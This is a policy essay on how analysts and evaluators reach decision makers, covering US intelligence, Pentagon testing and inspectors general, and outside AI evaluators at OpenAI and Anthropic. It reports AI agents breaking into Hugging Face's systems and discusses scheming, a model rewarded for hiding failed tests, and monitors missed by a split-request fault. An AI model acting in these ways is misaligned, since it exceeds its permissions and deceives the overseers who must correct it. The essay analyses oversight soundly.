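American intelligence officers have argued about analysts' independence since the 1940s. Sherman Kent, a Yale professor who had served in wartime intelligence, wrote in 1949 that a central intelligence organisation should stay outside every department that makes policy. *Intelligence and Policymaking* (Gomez, 2023) quotes his warning that it might otherwise become an "unabashed apologist for a given policy". Kent and another early writer, George Pettee, blamed some inaccurate military assessments in the Second World War on the analysts' closeness to commanders.

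Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in the 1980s and the whole agency from 1991 to 1993, worried that analysts' work went unread. He had worked on the White House staff and seen how little officials used the agency's papers. He argued that analysts have to know what policymakers are trying to achieve, what they already know and when they will decide. Without that, even an accurate paper may answer the wrong question or arrive too late. The documents on workplace hazards that NIOSH sent to a regulator who hadn't asked for them also went largely unused.

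Gates's career shows why people worry about assessors being close to decision makers. At his 1991 confirmation hearings, former colleagues accused him of slanting analysis of the Soviet Union to suit his hawkish superior, William Casey. Gates denied it, and the Senate confirmed him 64 to 31.

Despite his reputation for favouring distance, Kent thought it was much more dangerous for analysts to be too far from policymakers than too close, according to Gomez. He also objected to centralising the entire intelligence effort, because that would separate analysts from the people they served. So he and Gates agreed that analysts need guidance, and differed mainly over how much contact analysts could have with policymakers before it affected their judgement.

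Later reviewers have mostly sided with Gates. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, a chapter of a 1996 commission report on the American intelligence agencies, concluded that irrelevance was a greater danger than politicisation. The commission found that officials with an intelligence aide or a daily briefing were happier with the intelligence they got. This is weak evidence that the intelligence was better, since officials would also be happier if their aides told them what they wanted to hear. The commission's answer to this concern was that several experts review nearly every analysis, and some of them don't know the reader's biases.

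Gomez, who wants to place analysts inside policy offices, cites research suggesting that policymakers rarely make overt attempts to distort analysis. He also sees no evidence that keeping analysts at a distance stops policymakers from misrepresenting the analysis afterwards. Both points seem right, but an analyst can slant her work towards what she guesses her reader wants without any overt pressure, and researchers would find this hard to detect.

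### Pleasing the reader or losing him

When a decision maker dislikes the findings, an assessor may change the report to please them, as may have happened with the alarmist daily briefings that President Bush received before the Iraq war. If the assessor doesn't change the report, the decision maker may stop listening, as happened to the Israeli reviewer whose letters had no effect in 2023.

A board that keeps records can tell whether an evaluator has adapted her findings to the directors or the directors have stopped listening to her. The coordinator should store each evaluator's original verdict anyway to prevent cascades, and the directors can compare it with what she later told them. If a finding weakened without new evidence, that suggests she adapted. If her findings stay firm but her meetings get shorter, or the minutes contain no replies to her, the directors have probably stopped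 listening.

Distance from the board reduces an evaluator's temptation to please it but makes her report easier to ignore. A board can avoid much of this conflict by working closely with her on the questions and staying away while she answers them. The directors could tell her in March that they will decide in June whether to let a model use the internet unsupervised, and that they mainly want to know whether it can get round its limits. She would then know what to test and when to finish, as Gates wanted. If nobody on the board saw her results until she had filed them, she would also have the protection Kent wanted when she needs it most.

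This still assumes she keeps her job and has enough staff to do it. In the United States, Congress has tried to guarantee both by law for some government assessors.

### The Pentagon's test director

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions before the armed forces rely on them. Congress created the post in 1983 after scandals over faulty weapons, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

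The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, lets the director take her views to the Secretary of Defense and his deputy without any other official's approval. The law once had the director report to the Secretary personally, "without intervening review or approval". Congress deleted that sentence in 1993 and added the current right a year later. The current wording is less specific about whom she reports to, but it protects what matters most for an unwelcome finding, which is her right to take it to the Secretary without anyone else's approval.

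She can also see any record in the department that she considers necessary and send observers to tests. Every January she has to report to the Secretary and Congress at the same time, with an unclassified version if the main report is restricted. The army, navy and air force may comment in an appendix, but she sets the deadline and can publish without their comments, so they can't delay a report by refusing to agree to it.

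Her job is less secure than her access. She has no fixed term, and the president can remove her at any time, provided he tells Congress why. The law required that her budget be stated separately and that she have "sufficient professional staff". But before December 2025 it did not require the Secretary to request enough money, and it has never set a minimum number of posts.

### The cut to the test office

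On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, put its senior civilian leaders on leave, ended its contractor support and appointed an acting director. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

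The size of the cut depends on whether one counts staff or authorised posts. The office had 94 people before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), so the new limit of 45 cut its staff by about half. But it lost 76% of its 126 authorised civilian posts.

Hegseth didn't mention any finding he disliked, so the cut may not have been retaliation. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes a budget analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense who found it "suspicious" that the cut came before a huge increase in proposed military spending. Some of that money would go to a missile defence system that he expects to do badly in real tests. The timing is consistent with his suspicion, but also with a general effort to cut staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to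 DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that some former defence officials thought the change could get weapons to the forces faster, although they feared the loss of independent oversight.

The director's right to speak to the Secretary did not change, but her office could find out less. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173, but each authorised civilian post now covers about 5.8 programmes, up from 2.1. Staff told GAO, Congress's auditor, that they had to oversee weapons outside their expertise (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). Ending a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO credited the reorganisation with streamlining some processes, but staff said it raised the risk that weapons would reach the forces with undocumented faults.

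Congress responded in December 2025 by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the director to do her job. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office argues that the department was still not complying in August 2026. The letter is a political opponent's reading of GAO's audit, but the audit does describe an office with more work than it can handle. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, published in War on the Rocks in October, explains that Congress can't directly enforce its own statutes against a department that ignores them, so it has to use its control of money, its power to investigate or, in the end, impeachment.

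On 30 July 2026 the new director, Amy Henninger, closed 25 years of unclassified annual reports to the public. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. Henninger had promised at her 2025 nomination hearing to inform the public as much as possible. Laws that protect an assessor from her boss do little for the public when the assessor herself stops publishing. The department's reason, given in The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into a detailed picture of American weaknesses. That risk is plausible, but the watchdog group POGO reads a 2011 law as requiring the department to post the reports online, and it has put copies in its own archive.

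### The dismissal of the inspectors general

Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside government departments. Under a 1978 law, an inspector general reports to the head of the department, who generally can't stop an investigation. The department head must forward the inspector's regular reports to Congress and may add comments but not change the text. If the inspector finds a particularly serious problem, the report must reach Congress within seven days. A department head who wants to hide a finding therefore knows that Congress will soon read it.

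The president can dismiss an inspector general but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons for each dismissal. On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving either. The eight who later sued had all received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. The inspectors general had hardly had time to report anything about the new administration, so the dismissals don't look like a response to a particular finding.

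Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025 that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the plaintiffs. She held that being unable to work for 30 days was not irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) adds that if she had reinstated them, Trump could have given notice and fired them again. By her reasoning, the notice rule gave the inspectors little protection, since they could have gained only another month. The notice was more useful to Congress, which could have used the month to ask what each inspector was working on.

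Soskin (2025), a former inspector general supporting the government, argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* that even this rule went too far, because the Constitution lets a president remove such officials at will, with only narrow exceptions. The Supreme Court moved towards that view on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about two members of the Federal Trade Commission. They had seven-year terms, and by law the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The Court held by six votes to three that this limit was unconstitutional. It left one exception, for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" (quoted in National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor*, 2026).

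The ruling did not directly decide whether Congress can make a president wait 30 days before dismissing someone, but it makes stronger protection for inspectors general unlikely to survive. An assessment body that only gives advice might claim the exception, but the exception's limits are still unclear. Birle (2026) reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that an appeals court was considering Trump's attempt to remove members of two small boards in November 2026.

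### The National Intelligence Council

The clearest case of a removal following a disputed finding comes from the National Intelligence Council, which produces the American intelligence agencies' joint estimates. In March 2025 Trump invoked a wartime law of 1798 to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, claiming that Venezuela's government was directing it. In an assessment dated 7 April, the council concluded that the government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed, and the council included their view that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members to migrate.

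The assessment became public on 5 May, after a freedom of information request. About a week later Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office described the removals as part of ending the politicisation of intelligence. Emails published later that month showed that her acting chief of staff had asked for changes to the assessment so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. The emails make it hard to accept that politicisation by the analysts was the whole reason for the removals, though they do not prove Gabbard's motive.

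The two officials had little legal protection in these posts, because the director can remove council members at will. Ordinary intelligence officers may have slightly more. *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an appeals court upheld an order letting officers appeal their dismissal over diversity-related assignments. The case did not concern assessments, and such an appeal would come too late to save a disputed assessment.

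### Which protections held

| Protection | What tested it | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right of direct access | The cut to the test office | Remained in law, but the office could investigate less |
| Fixed term, with dismissal only for cause | The dismissals at the Federal Trade Commission | Failed in the Supreme Court |
| Notice and reasons | The dismissal of 17 inspectors general | The president ignored the rule, and the judge reinstated nobody |
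| Separate budget | The cut to the test office | Made the cut visible but did not prevent it |
| Congress as a second audience | The cut to the test office | Led to an audit and a new law, but auditors still found too few staff in June 2026 |
| Publication | The gang assessment and the test reports | Copies already public survived, but the official collection closed |

Publication did best in one respect, since nobody could withdraw the gang assessment once people had read it. But it did not protect the people who produced the assessment, and it may have hastened their removal. It also protects only released findings.

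A second audience helps most when it wants to hear the finding and has some power over the decision maker. The August 2026 letter came from Democrats, then in the minority. After the November elections, they were about to take control of both chambers and had promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The test director's legal duty to report to Congress hadn't changed, but it may matter much more in 2027.

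GAO's own status suggests a stronger protection. Its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove him, so Hegseth could not dismiss the auditors who examined his cut. Defence officials could still keep some of GAO's work from the public. In 2026 they blocked release of its annual report on the F-35 fighter by labelling it controlled information.

These cases can't show how often the protections work, because it isn't news when a president leaves an inspector alone to avoid trouble with Congress. The constitutional limits also don't apply to companies, so a board could give its head of testing a five-year contract that only the independent directors can end.

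### Whether a coordinator is a shield or a target

A coordinator can shield assessors by putting his own name on their findings. If four evaluators contribute to a report that recommends delay, the chief executive may not know which of them pressed for it, and will be angry with the head of safety, who signed it. Analysts from several agencies contributed to the gang assessment, but Gabbard removed the two people in charge of the council.

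The same case shows the weakness of relying on a coordinator. A director can change who edits every future joint estimate by replacing two people, and the replacements will know why their predecessors were removed. The test office had a similar weakness. It oversaw testing by all the armed services, so one memo weakened the check on all of them.

Having many assessors is not much safer than having one if the same person can dismiss them all. The inspectors general worked in separate departments and had no common chief, yet Trump removed 17 of them in a day. Similarly, an AI developer's chief executive could dismiss four outside evaluators if she had signed all their contracts. She could not do so alone if the board hired two of them and a government institute sent the other two.

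## How AI evaluators reach developers' boards

As of December 2026, at least one outside evaluator, Transluce, has a published right to reach the directors who oversee safety at a leading AI developer. Under its agreement with OpenAI, its full findings go to the board's safety committee, and it can take some complaints there directly. The right is narrow, and most findings about a model go through the developer's own staff first.

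### From a safety team to the directors

Suppose a tester on OpenAI's staff finds the split-request fault from the opening example. Her finding goes to the Safety Advisory Group, senior staff who advise on whether a model's risks are acceptable. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, OpenAI documents why it accepts a remaining risk and what could make that reasoning fail. This record could be very useful to directors because they could check new findings against it. For example, if OpenAI accepted the risk because its monitoring catches split requests, an evaluator who gets past the monitoring has shown that the reasoning no longer holds.

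The document refers readers to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a separate policy on severe risks, for how the final decision is made. Under the April 2025 edition, the chief executive or a delegate decides on a release after hearing the advisory group's recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Unless the committee asks for it, the tester's finding must pass through her managers, the advisory group and the chief executive before a director sees it.

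Outside evaluators enter this route partway up, at the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI "may" seek their opinions to help the group assess a proposed release, so the company chooses whether to consult them and the group coordinates their input.

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), joined it in September 2026. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director with his background can question a technical report without the head of safety explaining it. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano is also a non-voting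 observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. He can therefore raise a warning there but can't vote on the response.

OpenAI's Irish subsidiary provides its models in the European Union, and the subsidiary's board oversees their risks for the purposes of EU rules. OpenAI presents material changes in the framework to both the committee and the Irish board, but the framework has no similar rule for an evaluator's findings. An evaluator's warning could therefore reach the committee without reaching the Irish board.

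Evaluators' route to Anthropic's board used to depend heavily on one person. Before the company rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They reported the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who can choose a majority of its directors. Staff could anonymously tell the officer about breaches of the policy, and complaints about the officer went to a director instead. That exception covered only misconduct, so a tester who thought the officer had followed every rule but still underestimated a danger had no special channel for bypassing him.

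The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* assigned the review of dangerous capabilities to internal councils, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence. The councils are made up of senior staff, but they are still a step below the directors of Google's parent company.

### Why evaluators asked to come inside

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems scheme against the people who control them, also argues that much of the danger depends on the company as well as the model. An evaluator who only sends questions to a model can't tell whether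 the company's monitors cover every copy of it or how staff respond when it misbehaves.

Short visits are of limited use. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Mother Jones reports that the three had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

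In September, Altman promised employee-level access, following a similar promise from Anthropic, which chose Accenture. A large consultancy can supply staff used to handling clients' secrets. But if it also promotes a client's products, it has more to lose by displeasing that client than a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies. Reporting to Anthropic's directors would help Accenture only if it was willing to write something they might dislike.

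OpenAI published its own expectations for outside assessors ten days after Altman's promise. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), it listed four areas for them to test and seven principles for them to follow, one of which was that they give the company time to fix a fault before they publish it. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

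Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them, whether training encourages this behavior, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions, and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will check how good OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception are.

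Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might sell itself to the developer has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with it, although Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values staying separate.

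### What Transluce can take to the directors

Transluce's staff have six weeks inside OpenAI, starting in early December. They can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI can screen the staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and desks, but Transluce accepts no fee.

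If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. The dispute can then go up to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't work, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, according to Transluce's announcement.

This is close to the second degree of access described at the start, in which the decision maker gets an unedited report. Transluce has no stated right to attend or call a meeting, or to see the directors without management. Its right to approach the committee concerns the conditions of its work rather than its findings.

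The difference could matter within weeks. Suppose that in its second week Transluce discovers that OpenAI's main test for deception misses half the cases, and that OpenAI is relying on the test to release a model in the third week. Nobody has denied Transluce access or redacted anything, so it has no dispute to take to the committee. Its findings will reach the directors in full, but the announcement gives no date for that and no procedure for urgent findings. Transluce could ask its contact to warn the committee, but the warning would then go through a manager.

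The right is still valuable, especially for internal models. Transluce can't publish any results about those, so the committee may be the only reader outside management to learn of a serious fault in one. OpenAI can also ask for intellectual property and other non-public information to be redacted from the public report. Neither restriction applies to the directors' copy. Fear of leaks is a much weaker reason to keep a finding from a company's own board than from its competitors.

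Transluce will report publicly what further access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Directors can use this list without reading the technical chapters. For example, if OpenAI refused four requests about the same model, directors can ask why.

A second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, should follow in early 2027. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by thezvi, it will include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. That would let Transluce check whether anybody acts on the tests, a step that could not be observed in the studies of bank boards.

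### One finding under Apollo's terms

Apollo's agreement distinguishes sharply between what its team measures and what employees tell it. Suppose the team discovers that a model earns higher rewards in training when it hides failed software tests from the user. An engineer then says that her colleagues noticed this three months ago and carried on because the fix made the model slower. The team's finding shows a fault in training, but a board would probably care more about the engineer's account, which suggests that the company knowingly accepted the fault.

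Apollo would first look for more evidence. It can examine relevant code, data and training results, but only for the agreed questions, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it could look bad. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, because the training run that shows a fault most clearly may also contain the company's most valuable secrets. The reported terms don't name an independent person to determine OpenAI's real reason for withholding information.

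Next, Apollo would want to hear from the engineer's colleagues. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo's team may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone who isn't on the list approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. An engineer who wants to report that her manager ignored a fault may not want the company to know beforehand.

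Apollo could include the measured result in the first of its two public reports, which covers training. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. The engineer's account is harder to publish because Apollo needs OpenAI to formally confirm it on the record, or has to establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

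There is a reasonable case for attestation, because the engineer may have misremembered or may not know that another team fixed the fault last week. A remark over lunch shouldn't become a public accusation without a check. But readers can't tell much from a refusal to attest. OpenAI might decline because the account is wrong, because it is right and embarrassing, or because confirming it would reveal how the company trains its models.

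Apollo's published summary of its terms, which thezvi quotes, covers what the public may read but omits the most important step, access to the directors. It also doesn't specify how quickly OpenAI must answer a request for attestation, or what happens if Apollo finds something dangerous just before a release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes common protocols for oversight and dispute resolution, so Apollo may well have the same route to the committee as Transluce. Even so, a route for disputes would help with the engineer's account only if the two sides disagreed.

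The board could fill this gap without changing the publication rules. Attestation protects the company from unconfirmed public claims, and the committee can question the engineer directly. Apollo could send the committee one list of measured results and another of employees' statements, noting which statements OpenAI has confirmed.

### Secrecy and its price

Critics of the November agreements also object to how few people the assessors may talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their own blind spots.

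The choice of which employees assessors can interview affects whether they learn about a problem. Suppose 200 people worked on a training run, three of them know about a serious flaw, and the assessors may speak to 20. If the company picks the 20 at random, there is a 27% chance that they include at least one of the three. If a manager picks the 20 people who know the official account best, the chance could be much lower, even if the manager means no harm. A search of the company's messages might find all three in an afternoon.

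OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list and ask the company for official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

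The companies have real secrets to protect, and they worry that evaluators working inside could take proprietary information to competitors, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes. A description of how to get round a monitoring system is also useful to attackers until someone fixes the flaw. Slack is perhaps the hardest case, because it probably contains the company's frankest discussion of safety, mixed with personal remarks, legal advice and product plans.

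The terms have improved in one respect, because Apollo and Transluce can now publicly explain the limits on their work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduced parts of its earlier contracts, which required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. The terms were themselves confidential, so assessors could not freely tell readers what OpenAI had withheld from them. As recently as last summer, in a pilot review by METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, OpenAI received a full 61-page report while the public received a broad summary, and the two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

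An assessor that can explain the limits on its work is still bound by them. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. Apollo may only have been explaining the limits it had announced in November. But if the Nightingale researchers are right, the directors could receive an honest, unedited report that doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous.

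thezvi welcomes the pilots but points out another gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was smaller. An assessor who may study only the largest training run can't tell directors about a careless decision in a smaller one, however good her access to the board is.

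### The dismissal of three researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the company said the reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing connected to outside work on safety.

If the researchers did share secrets without permission, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act. A company can't let outsiders examine its most valuable systems if employees decide for themselves which confidential documents they receive. Other teams would also be less willing to give investigators candid documents if they expected leaks.

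Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they believed they had never gone beyond the mandates of their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They said that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was writing its policies while the work went on. They denied being the source of a press story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and argued that the story had damaged their efforts to limit such designs.

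Wang's case also involved an executive's email. She wrote that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. The letter also mentions rumours about a shared memo at board level, which the three say nobody had raised with them.

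Outsiders can't tell who is right from one side's letter and a brief description of the other side's reasons. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee might have followed her team's usual practice and still broken a rule that the company had written down or was about to write.

Balesni's account is the most relevant to direct access. He was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He wrote that he did so in discussion with board members and top executives, whom he understood to support it, and that he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. If his account is accurate, he had contact with directors before his dismissal, and it didn't protect his job. An employee with only informal access can't point to a rule that entitles her to it when someone objects.

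The three addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They could write to the directors without permission because they no longer worked at OpenAI. They asked the company to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, to avoid making models harder to monitor and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The last request would take little effort to meet and would help both employees and OpenAI, since a clear rule also makes it easier to dismiss someone who breaks it.

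The dismissals, even if justified, may affect the new assessments. An engineer on Apollo's approved list knows that METR's former contact lost his job after working closely with outsiders, so she may answer questions but volunteer nothing. Korbak and colleagues reported that former coworkers had become afraid to speak. Korbak's group has an interest in saying so, but some people have very likely become more careful.

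### What the rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) comes closest to giving employees a legal route to directors. It requires the largest developers to let employees who work on severe safety risks report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company must not share it with that person.

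This is a useful protection against filtering, because a manager can't lawfully keep these reports from the board. But it covers only reports of catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law, so a moderate fault may not qualify. Quarterly reporting is also slow if the release is next week. And the procedure is only for employees, so it excludes evaluators from Apollo or Transluce, even those who work in the developer's office.

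Developers can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, they divide responsibility for severe risks much as in the Three Lines Model, so somebody has to assure the supervising directors, or another independent body, that the whole process is adequate. Outside evaluators can contribute to that assurance where appropriate. Directors therefore hear about the process from someone other than the managers running it, but the code doesn't entitle an evaluator to tell them about a particular fault.

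The White House accord is a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, and no court can enforce it. ITPro reports that OpenAI's commitments under the accord include independent assessments of its safety controls, and that the company presented its November assessments as supporting its commitments. The accord also covers an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

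| Rule | What directors should receive | Whether an outside evaluator can use it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees' reports of severe dangers and the company's responses, at least quarterly | No | Law in California |
| EU code of practice | Assurance that the process for managing severe risks is adequate | Only if the developer brings her in | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law |
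| White House accord | Oversight through a board committee, with an outside auditor | Depends on how each company carries it out | None in court |

Lawsuits may influence directors more than any of these. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Such allegations give directors a strong reason to ask evaluators what else might go wrong. Directors may also prefer not to ask, for fear of leaving a record, but a rule like the one in Transluce's agreement sends them the full report whether or not they ask.

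### An audit of the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors do more than test a single model. They would verify developers' claims about safety and security and judge the companies' systems and practices against agreed standards, using deep but secure access to non-public information. The paper defines four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of limited length to continuous checks meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

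On this scale, OpenAI's pilots would be near the bottom. They last weeks or months, cover chosen questions and rely on the company for much of the evidence. A fuller audit would also address thezvi's complaint that nobody is checking whether OpenAI follows its own rules. For example, if the company promises to test every model before staff use it, an auditor could pick 20 models and look for their test records.

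Such an auditor would partly be a coordinator, because an opinion on the whole company has to combine many kinds of evidence. Her independence therefore matters more than that of an evaluator with a single finding. If she is too friendly to the company, the board may not hear about any serious problems, whereas if four evaluators each examine a different danger and one is too friendly, the board still hears frankly about the other three.

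Financial auditing offers a partial remedy. In American listed companies, the board's audit committee appoints the outside auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work, so the finance director can't choose who checks the accounts. An AI developer's board safety committee could hire its auditor the same way. Security staff could still screen individuals, but they would have to give the committee their reasons for rejecting anyone.

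Audits at the higher levels would need many skilled people, and the field is small. An auditor who spends a year checking one company's records can't spend that time looking for new dangers in any company's models. For the next few years, developers will probably have to use both partial audits and separate evaluations, and someone will have to combine the results.

### Who could combine the findings

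Suppose Apollo discovers that training rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, Transluce discovers that OpenAI's deception tests rarely create situations in which a model has mistakes to hide, and METR finds that the monitoring system missed a few hidden mistakes in the largest training run. Each result is moderately worrying, but together they mean that OpenAI is encouraging a behaviour that neither its tests nor its monitors can reliably detect.

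The assessors may not be able to combine their results themselves. The contracts that OpenAI published in 2025 barred assessors from disclosing its confidential information. If the new agreements contain a similar clause, Apollo can't show its evidence to Transluce without permission, and only OpenAI sees all the results. OpenAI could fix this by letting the assessors meet in the secure space where they already work, so no documents would have to leave the building.

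Someone would still have to write the comparison for the board, and every candidate inside a developer has drawbacks. The team that manages outside assessments knows all the evaluators and their work. But it also negotiates their access, so a report that access was too narrow would be a criticism of that team.

The Safety Advisory Group has the technical knowledge, but it also advises on whether to release models, and some findings will imply that its earlier advice was wrong. Internal auditors usually have a better reporting line and know how to combine reports without taking over the work, but few could judge whether a training run rewards deception. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had to help make the decision as well as collect the evidence for it.

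The best choice is probably a small technical staff employed by the board safety committee. Two or three people could receive every assessor's full report at the same time as management does, and record each assessor's verdict before that assessor sees the others. They could then bring the assessors together, write a comparison of their verdicts and attach any dissent in the dissenter's own words. The committee would set the staff's pay and decide whether to keep them.

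The people who compare the evaluators' findings should have no say in which evaluators the company hires, what those evaluators may inspect or what they may publish. They also need a deadline, after which the directors receive the separate findings even if the comparison isn't finished.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst that people might do with it. The company recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the rest. The committee's staff could keep the same kind of record for every finding from every assessor, along with who has to reply and by what date.

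A staff like this could itself end up filtering what directors hear, because its members would work near the company's managers for years and directors would come to rely on their summaries. Transluce has the right to take disputes about conditions straight to the committee. OpenAI could limit the filtering by giving all four assessors this right and extending it to urgent findings. An assessor who disagreed with the comparison, or who found something dangerous a week before a release, could then write to the directors directly and copy the staff.

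## How AI evaluators reach ministers and heads of government

A developer's board can act only on the developer's own models. If the split-request trick from the opening example works on models from three companies, a government could warn all three and tell hospitals and banks to prepare. But someone in the government would first have to hear about the trick and understand that it affects more than one company.

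### Britain

Britain initially gave its AI evaluators a very short route to the head of government. In June 2023, it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and announced that he would report directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and to the technology secretary. Hogarth was therefore the only person between the taskforce's testers and the Prime Minister.

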